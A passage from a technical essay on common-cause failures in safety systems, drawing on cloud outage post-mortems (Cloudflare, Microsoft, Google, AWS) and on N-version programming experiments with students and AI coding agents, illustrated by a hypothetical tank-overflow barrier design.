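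At 14:30 Cloudflare replaced the bad file with an earlier one, and most traffic recovered. All its systems were working normally by 17:06. A second copy of the new file would have contained the same duplicates, but automatically returning to the last working version could have kept bot detection running on slightly old data. Cloudflare now plans to check its own configuration files as carefully as it checks data from users.

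The two incidents had different immediate causes. CrowdStrike's rule required an input that the software did not supply, while Cloudflare's file contained more features than the software could hold. But in both, the program accepted a file from its own company without handling an obvious kind of error. Both companies also had reason to send updates quickly, because attackers change their methods and a delay leaves customers exposed.

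A tank's alarm limits rarely change, so its owner has much less reason to update every barrier at once. Suppose an engineer raises the limit in the shared configuration file from 9 metres to 9.9, a change meant for a taller tank. Ordinary checks would accept the file because its format is right and the new limit is less than the tank's height. No barrier would then act until the liquid was 10 centimetres from the top. A second sensor would not help, because every barrier would compare the correct level with the wrong limit.

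### Missing data that leaves every monitor blind

A monitor that raises an alarm only when it detects something suspicious may give no warning if the relevant data never arrive. Microsoft's customers were exposed to this problem in September 2024, when a fault caused gaps in the security logs of several cloud products. Security teams use these logs, which record events such as sign-ins, to look for intruders.

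According to Microsoft's preliminary review, quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, a bug in Microsoft's monitoring agents stopped some of them from properly uploading logs to an internal platform from about 23:00 UTC on 2 September. A fix that Microsoft had released for its log collection service triggered the bug. Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September and began restarting the agents periodically, according to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*. The restarts recovered some of the data but could delay the logs.

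Microsoft's notice to customers, which Business Insider reported first, gave the period as 2 to 19 September. The later review listed longer gaps for some services. Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* gives 5 September to 3 October for Microsoft Sentinel, which collects security data and raises alerts.

Sentinel, Defender for Cloud and Purview all received sign-in and activity logs from Microsoft Entra, the company's identity service, through the Azure Monitor service. Digitpatrox reports from Microsoft's review that the incomplete Entra logs affected all three. If an intruder's sign-in was missing from those logs, none of the products could find it there, however good its detection methods were. A customer might reasonably have expected one to notice an event that another missed, because they are separate products with different tasks.

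Suppose three security products read the same log, and each misses 10% of recorded intrusions, independently of the others. All three would then miss 1 in 1,000 recorded intrusions. If the log contains no trace of 5% of all intrusions, all three would miss about 51 in 1,000, 50 of them because they were never recorded.

Microsoft said that the fault was not related to a security compromise and that customers' services kept running. The uninterrupted service probably made the gap harder for customers to notice. Because of the gap, the lack of alerts during those weeks is not good evidence that there were no intrusions.

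A second feed could have helped here if it did not use the same agents. For example, a company's own firewall records could have shown a connection from an unfamiliar place, although they would not have replaced every missing sign-in record. A second security product with its own copy of the incomplete Entra log would have had the same gaps.

Partial loss is also harder to detect than total loss. A timer on the tank can close the valve if no reading arrives for a minute, but it won't react if the feed loses nine readings in ten and one still arrives every 30 seconds. If the sensor numbers its readings, each barrier can detect lost readings by checking for missing numbers. The sensor has to add the numbers, because if the distribution program added them, they would run in an unbroken sequence even if some readings had never reached it.

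## One cloud or network service behind several barriers

Even if the tank's owner gave each barrier its own software, level sensor and settings, all three barriers would still run on remote computers and need several general services to respond to a rising level. A list of safety components would probably omit these services.

| Service | What it does | What the tank could lose without it |
|---|---|---|
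| Name lookup | Converts a name into a computer's network address | Programs can't find the valve or one another |
| Sign-in | Checks the credentials of people and programs | Barriers can't reconnect, and the operator can't log in |
| Configuration | Supplies settings, such as the alarm limit | A barrier that restarts has no limit to compare with the level |
| Network | Carries readings and commands | Readings don't arrive, and the valve gets no order |
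| Power | Runs the sensor, the valve and the computers | Anything without its own supply stops |
| Alert delivery | Carries alarms to people by email, text or phone | The software detects the problem, but nobody hears about it |

A very short fault can disrupt one of these services for hours. Google Cloud traces an outage on 15 July 2026 to a 3-millisecond voltage drop in the electricity supply and the response of the utility's protective breaker. Three of its services had interruptions for 14 hours and 55 minutes.

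One mistake can also spread across a whole network. On 25 January 2023, Microsoft was changing a router's address. ZDNET's *That big Microsoft 365, Teams, and Outlook outage?* quotes the company's explanation that a command made this router send messages to all the others on its wide-area network. Those routers all recalculated their routes and could not forward traffic correctly until they had finished. The outage affected email, Teams chat, an administration portal and two Defender security products. A customer might have counted a Defender alert and an email to the security team as separate protections, but both depended on that network. Microsoft's explanation gives no evidence that an intruder took advantage of the outage.

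### Several data centres under one control service

Cloud companies group their data centres into regions, and many customers run copies of a program in more than one region. This protects them against a fire or a local power cut, but much less against a fault in the control plane, the software that manages all the regions. According to BTW Media's *one policy every region*, the control plane determines whether a customer may create new resources, which policy applies and where traffic should go. Programs can often continue their existing work without it, but they may need it to start a replacement or switch to another region.

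Google Cloud's failure on 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, a program that checks requests against policies and usage limits. Google ran a separate copy in each region and had released new code for the program one region at a time, to catch any fault before it reached every customer. But the faulty part of the code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and no such change occurred during the release. Willison (2025) quotes Google's admission that the code lacked proper error handling and a switch for turning it on gradually.

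At about 10:45 am Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. The database copied it to every region within seconds, because Google manages usage limits globally. Each region's copy of Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again, according to Google's report as reproduced on the status page of Ventrata, a customer. Google had released the code in stages, but not the data that triggered the fault.

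The outage lasted 7 hours and 27 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025). BTW Media notes that the main failure did not directly affect existing streaming and infrastructure resources. If the tank's shutdown controller had already been running on a rented Google server, it might have kept working. A controller that had to call a Google service for each decision could have stopped, and a spare copy in another region would have been exposed to the same fault.

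### An empty address record at AWS

Running copies of the same program in separate data centres helped cause an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 20 October 2025. The fault was in name lookup for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a program that regularly writes a plan of the addresses where the database can take requests. Three copies of another program, called the Enactor, put these plans into effect. Each copy runs in a different zone, or separate group of data centres, so that updates continue if one zone fails.

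The failure happened in five steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then suffered unusual delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile, another Enactor applied a much newer plan.
3. The delayed Enactor reached the database's main regional address and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its earlier check was now out of date.
4. The other Enactor deleted plans that were many versions old, including the one that had just come back into use.
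5. The main address record was now empty, and the system was in a state that no Enactor could update. Engineers had to repair it by hand.

The Enactors ran independently but wrote to the same record, which allowed two of them to interfere with each other. The redundancy protected AWS against the loss of a zone but also made this kind of error possible.

The database was working, but programs could not find its address. The address record went blank at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, and engineers restored it at 2:25 am the next day. The event lasted until 2:20 pm because the fault had already spread to services with different functions.

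New virtual servers were among the first things affected. AWS keeps a "lease" on each physical machine that hosts them, and renewing a lease requires DynamoDB. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back, the lease manager had so many leases to renew that the attempts timed out before it could finish them, and the failed attempts added to the queue. The lease manager began to recover only after engineers limited new work and restarted parts of the system.

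This left a backlog of network settings for new servers. A health checker tested some of those servers before their settings arrived, marked them as failed and removed healthy capacity from use. Engineers stopped these automatic removals at 9:36 am. The health checker was a barrier against bad servers, but late data from another service made it cause further failures.

An outage can leave every barrier working but remove the protection against the next fault. In this outage, servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, so the outage alone would not have stopped the tank's controller if it had been on one of them and had not needed DynamoDB. But if the controller had crashed at 3 am, AWS could not have started a replacement.

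Moving one of the barriers to another region would not have guaranteed its independence either. Some customers had trouble signing in to the AWS console in other regions. For about an hour and a half, users of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries with certain credentials anywhere in the world, because a defect made the service look up user groups in Northern Virginia. AWS lists many business functions that failed, including customer-service calls in which callers heard a busy tone or silence, but it does not identify a safety barrier that failed when someone needed it.

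### A dependency inside a supplier

Google's outage also disabled services that Cloudflare sold under its own name. Many Cloudflare products read their settings or users' identities from a storage service called Workers KV. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, explain that Workers KV relied on one central data store, partly hosted by an outside cloud provider, even though the service ran separately in each of Cloudflare's locations so that it would have no single point of failure. Cloudflare had removed another storage provider during a redesign, which left a gap in redundancy.

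TechTarget links the disruption to Google Cloud's outage, though Hartman and Desai do not name the outside provider. Around 90% of requests to Workers KV failed, and the services that used it were disrupted for about two and a half hours.

Suppose a plant had hosted its controller on Google Cloud and used Cloudflare to check who could log in to it. A review of its contracts would probably have counted two independent suppliers. To find the connection between them, the owner would have had to ask which suppliers Cloudflare used, for which products, and whether the answer had changed since the last review.

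Even different ways into Cloudflare's own dashboard, where customers manage their settings, depended on the same storage:

| Sign-in method | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Password | It needed Turnstile, the check that a visitor is human, which was unavailable |
| Google account | It needed Workers KV |
| Company single sign-on | It needed Access, Cloudflare's login-control product, which needed Workers KV |

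The company's programming interface did keep working, so a customer who had prepared to use it could still have changed some settings.

Cloudflare's AI services failed too. Workers AI, which runs AI models for customers, could not answer any requests because it got its routing information from Workers KV. AI Gateway, which passes requests to AI models, had errors on up to 97% of requests. If the tank's owner had used rival vendors' models for the warning model and the alarm assistant but sent both sets of requests through AI Gateway, the owner would probably have lost both products.

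The outage stopped legitimate users from logging in, but there is less evidence that it reduced protection. Hartman and Desai say that no attack or other security event caused the outage, and that Access and a traffic filter called Gateway blocked users they could not check. Some protection did weaken, because certain remote-login sessions that should have recorded every command failed to save their logs, and an investigator could not have relied on those records later. Robinson and Trautmann describe Cloudflare's subsequent redesign of the storage service in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance*.

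### Redirected traffic at Microsoft

Microsoft had two gateway systems of different designs in front of its Microsoft 365 services, so that many services could switch from one to the other during a fault. On 12 November 2026, such a switch helped bring down the gateway that received the extra traffic. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the company's final review, attributes the failure to a hidden defect in the Windows configuration on the servers used by Exchange Online, its email service. The defect made the servers stop responding under heavy load.

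Microsoft had introduced the defect in July with a fix for these servers. It released the fix gradually and saw no problems for more than three months. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026), Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna explained why tests had missed the defect. Many tasks were competing for the same internal resource. This problem is worse on machines with more processor cores, and the test laboratory had mostly used weaker machines.

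Three ordinary conditions then coincided. A routing problem in the eastern United States caused Teams to switch to the Exchange gateway at 01:07 UTC, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service. North American traffic reached its daily peak about 15 hours later. Lamanna's early statement attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue the day before, but the final review describes planned maintenance.

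An example with invented numbers shows why the combination mattered. Each of 100 servers should be able to carry 120 units of traffic, but stops at 100 because of the defect. At the daily peak, each server usually carries 80 units.

| Condition at the daily peak | Load on each working server |
|---|---|
| All 100 servers working | 80 |
| 14 servers out of service | 93 |
| 10% more traffic from Teams | 88 |
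| Both changes together | 102 |
| Both changes, after 10 more servers fail | 116 |

Either change alone would have been harmless, but together they took the load past 100, and each server that stopped sent its traffic to the rest. This redirection would have kept the service running if one server's power supply had failed. Here it made the failure worse because every server had the same defect and the extra load triggered it.

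Microsoft had also divided its servers into groups, with barriers called bulkheads that should have confined a failure to one region but did not. Lamanna attributed this to a separate issue that he did not describe, as iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* points out. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the final review, when North American capacity ran out, the traffic management system sent users to other regions and overloaded those too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive.

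Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) used traffic data from many broadband providers and found 32 locations where Exchange traffic collapsed. Half of these locations fell below half their normal traffic within 14 minutes, and total traffic was down 84% after an hour. Infoblox dates the collapse from 17:35 UTC on 12 November, but Microsoft's record has the impact starting at 16:20 UTC and lasting 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Access varied by region and time, as 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* notes, so not every customer lost email for the whole period.

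The second gateway helped Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive, which moved away from the failing servers and recovered early. Exchange could not move. Having two different gateways therefore protected Teams when each gateway failed in turn, but it exposed Exchange to a problem that had begun at the other gateway.

The effects on emergency and health services are harder to establish. In Britain, the National Police Chiefs' Council reported disruption to some forces' email and online reporting, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. The public could still reach the police by telephone, and the council advised people with urgent concerns to do so, using 999 in an emergency.

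IBTimes Australia reports that the outage caused problems at hundreds of NHS hospitals, general practices and community services. Some staff went back to paper records, and some operations did not go ahead. The outage also disrupted urgent referrals, including those for suspected or known cancer. In Toronto, the hospital group Unity Health declared a "code grey", its signal for an infrastructure failure. These effects may be serious, since a delayed referral could harm a patient, but they do not prove that a safety barrier failed on demand. Proof would require evidence that the outage stopped a barrier from working on a particular occasion when someone needed it.

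Email shows why the two kinds of loss need separate measures. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages and extended the delivery retry period from 24 to 48 hours. An invoice that arrives a day late is still useful. But if the tank's alarm assistant had emailed the operator about a rising level and the message had arrived the next day, Microsoft would have counted it as delivered even though the barrier had failed.

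### One event that sends everyone to the same fallback

Load coupling occurs when one event makes many users turn to the same fallback at once. The fallback may have no fault of its own and work well on an ordinary day.

Waymo described a surge in its driverless taxis' requests for remote confirmation during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Having a person confirm what a car should do is a sensible fallback when one car meets something unusual. But a power cut can put out the traffic lights across a whole district, so many cars may ask for help in the same few minutes. The surge shows that the cars' requests were not independent of one another, though it is not evidence that any car drove dangerously.

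Suppose the tank's remote operator watches 40 similar tanks. Each tank normally sends one request a day, which takes the operator three minutes to handle, so requests rarely queue. Then a regional power cut disturbs all 40 sites during deliveries, and the 40 requests arrive together. If a tank overflows half an hour after an unanswered request, the operator can deal with ten in time, and the other 30 overflow unless another barrier works.

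This would be hard to see in the operator's annual record. With one such power cut a year, the 40 tanks would send 14,640 requests, and the operator would be late for 30, or about 1 in 490. A safety analyst who used that figure as the operator's probability of failure on demand would badly underestimate the danger during a power cut, when the probability is 75%. The tanks' own barriers might also lose power in the same cut.

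Load can spread from a failed service to an unrelated one. During Cloudflare's outage in June 2025, customers' devices kept trying to register with the company's security service. The extra requests overloaded several Cloudflare locations, including São Paulo and Atlanta, and its traffic system moved ordinary website traffic elsewhere. Some of it did not move as expected, and visitors had delays or errors.

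Microsoft's Azure cloud had a similar outage in October 2025. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* reports that a bad configuration change stopped many of the machines that deliver online content. A software bug had disabled the check that should have rejected the change. Traffic then spread unevenly across the remaining machines, and service worsened in some regions that the configuration fault had not reached.

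A useful test of a fallback must have all the users arrive together with some of the usual capacity missing, as in a real event, because testing one user at a time cannot reveal load coupling.

### Block, allow or continue on old data

When a barrier can't reach a service it needs, it can block the action, allow it, or continue with the last information it received. Any of these can be safe in one place and dangerous in another.

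Cloudflare designed Access and Gateway to refuse users they can't check, which engineers call failing closed. This is reasonable when the main danger is an intruder, but it can also keep out the person who needs to deal with an emergency. If the tank's operator had to log in through Access to stop a delivery, and Access couldn't check users, the operator would be locked out of the controls.

Cloudflare's WARP program sends a device's traffic through the company's network. WARP had an emergency override that could disconnect devices if that network failed, but the override also depended on Workers KV, so it was unavailable during the outage.

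By contrast, Cloudflare used switches it had prepared in advance to stop the failure of its human check from blocking visitors. While the switches were on, someone could reuse a valid token, which is the proof of having passed the check. A bot that attempted the check would still have failed it. Hartman and Desai describe token reuse as a possible way in for an attacker but do not report that anyone used it.

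Old data can keep a barrier working for a time. About 10% of requests to Workers KV did not fail in the same way, mostly because the answers were already stored locally. How long this is safe depends on how fast conditions change. Suppose the liquid in the tank rises 2 centimetres a minute and the alarm limit is 1 metre from the top. A five-minute-old reading is 10 centimetres too low, which leaves plenty of time to act. An hour-old reading is 1.2 metres too low, so the tank could be full while the controller's reading was still below the alarm limit.

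Credentials also expire. During Cloudflare's outage, some users with valid sessions could keep working but could not renew those sessions. Suppose each of the tank's three barriers has to renew its sign-in every 12 hours, and the identity service is unavailable for three hours. Each barrier then has a 25% chance of needing to renew during the outage. If the three renewal times are unrelated, the chance that all three fall within the outage is 0.25³, or about 1.6%. If an engineer restarted all three barriers together after maintenance, their renewals fall due together and the chance is 25%, which is 16 times as high.

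Software may also fail to detect that a service has failed. AWS designed its customer-support site to move to another region in an emergency, and to bypass a program that supplied account details if that program did not respond. On 20 October 2025 the site moved successfully, but the program responded with invalid answers. The bypass therefore did not operate, and the site blocked legitimate customers from opening or reading support cases for almost three hours.

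When a controller on the hypothetical tank can't sign in during a delivery, it leaves the inlet valve open, even if the identity service fails closed. "Closed" means no access for the identity service and no flow for the valve, and safety reviewers could easily miss the difference if they don't say which meaning they intend.

### Repairs that need the broken service

Engineers can't repair a service quickly if their tools depend on it. AWS engineers had identified the name-lookup fault by 12:38 am, 50 minutes after it began. They then had to use temporary measures to restore some internal connections and repair important tools before they could continue the recovery. Those measures were in place by 1:15 am. When the lease manager later collapsed, engineers had no established recovery procedure and tried several remedies before one worked.

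Microsoft's network failure in January 2023 also stopped automatic repair systems that normally removed unhealthy devices and chose better routes for traffic. Most services had recovered by 09:00 UTC, but some routes began losing more data at 09:35 because the repair systems were still paused. Engineers had to restart them by hand, and the network did not recover fully until 12:43.

In November 2026, Microsoft's repaired servers kept failing under demand from waiting users, as email programs and phones repeatedly tried to reconnect. Infoblox measured connection attempts at up to 68% above the expected level, while responses were about 73% below it. Researchers call this a metastable failure, in which the backlog keeps the system down even after the original fault has gone. Microsoft's automatic recovery could not cope with it. According to El Cronista, engineers had to take each server out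 of service, restart it, apply the correction, restart it again and return it to use.

The engineers also had trouble keeping track of what was happening. IBTimes UK reports that staff exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats, and that an internal memo described a "fog of war" with diagnostic data scattered across several systems. Teams worked for most of the outage because it could switch away from the failing gateway. If it had been unable to switch, as Exchange was, the engineers could have lost their way to communicate along with the service they were trying to repair.

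A cloud provider's official notices may reach customers late. Google's engineers were investigating the June 2025 failure within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. But GitLab's *Incident Review*, a customer's record of the same event, notes that Google's status page did not acknowledge a problem until 18:49 UTC, about an hour after it started. If a plant had waited for that notice before sending someone to the tank, the level, rising at 2 centimetres a minute, would have gone up by 1.2 metres.

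## Whether separately built versions fail independently

The tank's barriers could still fail on the same demand even if the owner removed every shared dependency described so far. Separate teams could write the barriers' software, and the programs could run on different computers and read different sensors, but the teams might make the same mistake. Researchers have measured how often that happens by having many people, and more recently many AI models, each write a program for the same task.

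### Several versions and a vote

In N-version programming, N teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. Every version receives the same input, and a voting program takes the majority answer as correct. Some systems have only two versions, which can reveal a mistake by disagreeing but can't form a majority to correct it. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, give the example of railway signals near Gothenburg that turned red if two programs disagreed.

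The promised reliability depends on the assumption that the versions fail independently. If three versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is then

3p²(1 − p) + p³, with p = 0.001

or about 3 in a million. If all three contain the same fault, it is still 1 in 1,000.

The idea comes from hardware, where spares protect well against wear. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that redundancy does not automatically give the same protection against design faults in software. Supporters hoped it would. Algirdas Avizienis, the method's best-known advocate, suggested that combining versions without the usual testing might both lower costs and raise reliability.

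### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of the assumption that separately built versions fail independently in 1986. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program received a set of radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and determined whether to launch an interceptor.

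Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers used a different 200 for each program, because a shared set might have filtered out the common faults they wanted to study. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. A program failed on an input if it crashed or got any of its 241 results wrong. This definition is strict, since 240 of those results are intermediate steps towards the launch decision.

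Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. To test independence, Knight and Leveson took each program's own failure rate and calculated

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

as if the programs were independent. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives the resulting prediction as 127 inputs in the million. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. The excess is even more striking for larger groups. Independence would predict less than one input on which three or more programs failed, and there were 704. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

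A shared teacher or course does not explain these coincident failures, because programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably not have failed on the same input even once. In a preliminary analysis, every fault that several programs shared appeared in programs from both universities.

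### Similar faults and coincident failures

The researchers found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Some were mistakes in geometry. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these values. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed, so did the first.

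Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference with exact arithmetic, but the programs had to compare numbers to six significant digits. When an angle is close to a straight line, its cosine hardly changes as the angle does, so two different angles can appear equal. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs.

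Two programs can fail on the same inputs because of different mistakes, and sharing a mistake does not always make them fail together. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found apparently unrelated errors that tended to cause failures on the same inputs, because some inputs are difficult for several parts of the calculation. Eckhardt and Lee had modelled this effect as variation in difficulty between inputs. An engineer comparing two programs' lists of bugs could easily miss it.

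Avizienis and some of his former students claimed that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults in Knight and Leveson's programs. They cited their own experiment with six programs, in which they removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a vote depends on coincident failures, not identical faults, and that they could find no evidence that the other group had tested independence. A NASA-led team had meanwhile repeated the test on 20 programs from four universities, developed with a process close to the one the critics recommended, and also had to reject independence.

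### The same specification given to coding agents

AI coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, drawn from five agent systems, 23 models and three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust).

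Of the 69 combinations, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Twelve of the others never produced the required program, five produced one that crashed immediately, and only four failed because of a wrong answer. On the next million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs made no mistakes.

The remaining 21 programs did not fail independently. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. This comparison understates the dependence, because one very faulty program accounts for most of the expected overlap. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, when about 3 would be expected. Shape of Code gives somewhat different figures for each language but reaches the same conclusion.

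Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Three of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. For two of these conditions, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them. The two circles are very different for a long, flat triangle, such as one with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1). A circle of radius 5 encloses all three points, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they do not.

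The entry tests were unlikely to catch it, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

### Why a change of agent or language made little difference

Ron and colleagues compared programs in pairs, leaving out any pair in which one program never failed. Among the remaining pairs, 81 of the 146 written in different languages (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents (55%), compared with 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent (65%).

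Changing the programming language would not prevent the circle mistake, because the model chooses the wrong circle before it writes any code. A different language can help with coding errors. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) cites van der Meulen and Revilla's study of over 36,000 programs, which found more variety in errors between languages. For example, programmers were more likely to get a certain kind of loop wrong in C than in Pascal.

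Different agents may make the same geometric mistake because their models learned from much of the same text. Ron and colleagues list shared training data as a possible influence, but their experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the problem's difficulty. In 1986, people without any such training also made some of the same mistakes as each other on this specification.

The choice of agent did affect how often programs failed. All 11 Codex programs that passed the entry tests had no failures, while every other agent produced at least one faulty program. However, each combination was run only once, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

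### Unclear rules, misunderstood rules and wrong rules

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That fairly describes another problem they found, but not the circle mistake. The programs misapplied the specification's test of whether the points can be "contained within or on a circle", which plainly means a circle that encloses them.

The rule about angles was ambiguous. Three points form two angles that add up to 360 degrees, and under the glossary, programmers could use either. Both give the same answer with exact arithmetic. But with six significant digits, angles near 0.5 radians can be told apart if they differ by a millionth of a radian, while angles near 5.8 radians must differ by a hundred-thousandth. Programs that measured different angles could therefore disagree in borderline cases. Some of the Gemini programs measured a different angle from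 the reference program, so the experiment counted them as wrong although they had followed the glossary.

Knight and Leveson had revised the specification after an earlier experiment and believed that none of the common faults they found came from the specification. They may have been right about those faults, but the revised specification still contained the ambiguity.

A specification can also be clear but wrong. If it gives the alarm limit for a taller tank, every version will vote to leave the valve open when it should close. Ashmore and colleagues write that N-version programming cannot solve the problem of an incorrect requirement. They note that DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, treats any work completed before the versions diverge as a possible source of common errors.

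These problems differ in how easily the owner can detect them. An ambiguous rule will often make the versions disagree, which alerts the owner to a problem. A misunderstood rule causes disagreement only if some versions get it right. A wrong rule produces no disagreement, so someone has to compare the specification with the actual tank to find the error.

### What voting gained

Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 programs and counted a failure whenever at least two members were wrong. Single programs averaged 387 failures per million inputs, while groups averaged 131. The share with no failures was 56% for single programs and 68% for groups.

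The worst results improved much more than the merely bad ones:

| Failures per million inputs | One program | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 387 | 131 |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
| Worst case | 10,469 | 419 |

The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. One of the 18 was the worst program, which also failed on about 10,000 inputs that every other program handled correctly. On those inputs, the other two programs in its group outvoted it, so the worst case fell sharply. But when two programs in a group shared the circle mistake, they outvoted the third even if it was right. That happened in 5,406 groups, or 31%, and each failed on the same 419 inputs. The 95th percentile could hardly change, because far more than 5% of the groups were affected.

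That one program also accounts for much of the fall in the average. Without it, the average would be about 173 for a single program and 123 for a vote, a reduction of 29% instead of 66%.

Voting was considerably more effective in the 1986 experiment, where it cut the average from about 700 failures per million to about 40, according to figures in Knight and Leveson's reply to their critics. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have cut the average to about 1 per million in 1986 and about 0.3 in the 2026 experiment. The agents' programs were better on average than the students', but more of their remaining failures came from a single mistake, of a kind that voting cannot correct. Shape of Code cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the difference in quality, because people in later experiments also had much lower error rates than the 1986 students.

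Instead of taking a majority vote, the system could let any one of three controllers close the tank's valve. A shared mistake would then defeat the system only if all three had made it. With 18 faulty programs out of 48, that would be true of 816 groups of three, or about 5%. As with two level sensors, this arrangement would cause more needless stops.

All these figures come from one specification and one program per combination. Another run could have produced more or fewer programs with the circle mistake, and a different task would have had different sources of error. The specification has also been public since 1986, so it may have been in some models' training data. The groups with no failures in a million random inputs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3 per million. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software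 Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption for software that has to be extremely reliable.

### A wider test on 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers many specifications and repeated runs, rather than one of each. The researchers gave 12 models 224 programming-contest problems. For each problem, every model wrote five programs in each combination of five languages and three instruction styles, for a total of 900 programs across the 12 models. The researchers discarded the 41% that failed basic tests and ran the rest on ordinary inputs and on edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows.

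On average, 66% of the pairs they compared failed together significantly more often than independence would predict on ordinary inputs, and 72% did so on edge cases. Their average measure of overlap also rose, from 2.04 on ordinary inputs to 3.39 on edge cases, and they conclude that failures coincide more on difficult inputs. But much of that rise is probably due to the number of tests, since there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary inputs. The measure equals the correlation between two programs' failures multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, so it increases with T even if the correlation stays the same. Both overlap averages correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

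Voting brought a modest improvement. Average reliability, the share of cases in which a program or a vote passed every test, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five. Nogueira and colleagues divide this gain by the gain that independent failures would have produced:

| How the five versions were chosen | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 |
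| All in the same language | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 |
| All with the same style of instruction | 0.42 |
| With at least two styles | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most, and varying the instructions made little difference, but mixed groups still got less than half of the possible benefit. The best pairing of models, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.69 with five versions.

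The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs to see why they failed. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault. The task was to work out how values on a grid were connected, and these programs used only totals such as the grid's dimensions, not the arrangement. Programs with different failure patterns can therefore stem from the same misconception, and they might fail together on new inputs.

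Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. They suggest that stronger models avoid simple errors that weaker ones share, such as using a method too slow for large inputs. Earlier studies by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues found the opposite for multiple-choice questions, where more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Both patterns could be real, since the tasks and measures differ. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models available, so their results don't show which pattern applies to those models.

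The reliability figures would not apply to other software, because the researchers left out problems that were very easy or very hard for the models. Both 2026 studies are also preprints, and Ghanem relies on them for the direction of the effect but not its size.

No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98. The strongest pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. Adding weaker models to a vote may therefore not help an owner who can identify the best model in advance, though it would still reduce other owners' chance of depending on a bad one.

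## Designing barriers that do not share a cause

The hypothetical tank's three barriers share a level feed and an identity service, and two of them also share a vendor's model. The owner can remove most of these dependencies by giving a barrier its own equipment or by building it differently. Separate equipment is the better place to start, because even a very different program will fail if it acts on the same false reading.

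The shutdown controller is the easiest barrier to separate. It needs only a level reading, a limit and a way to close the valve, so it doesn't have to run in the cloud. The owner could move it to a small computer beside the tank and give it:

- its own level sensor, wired straight to the computer
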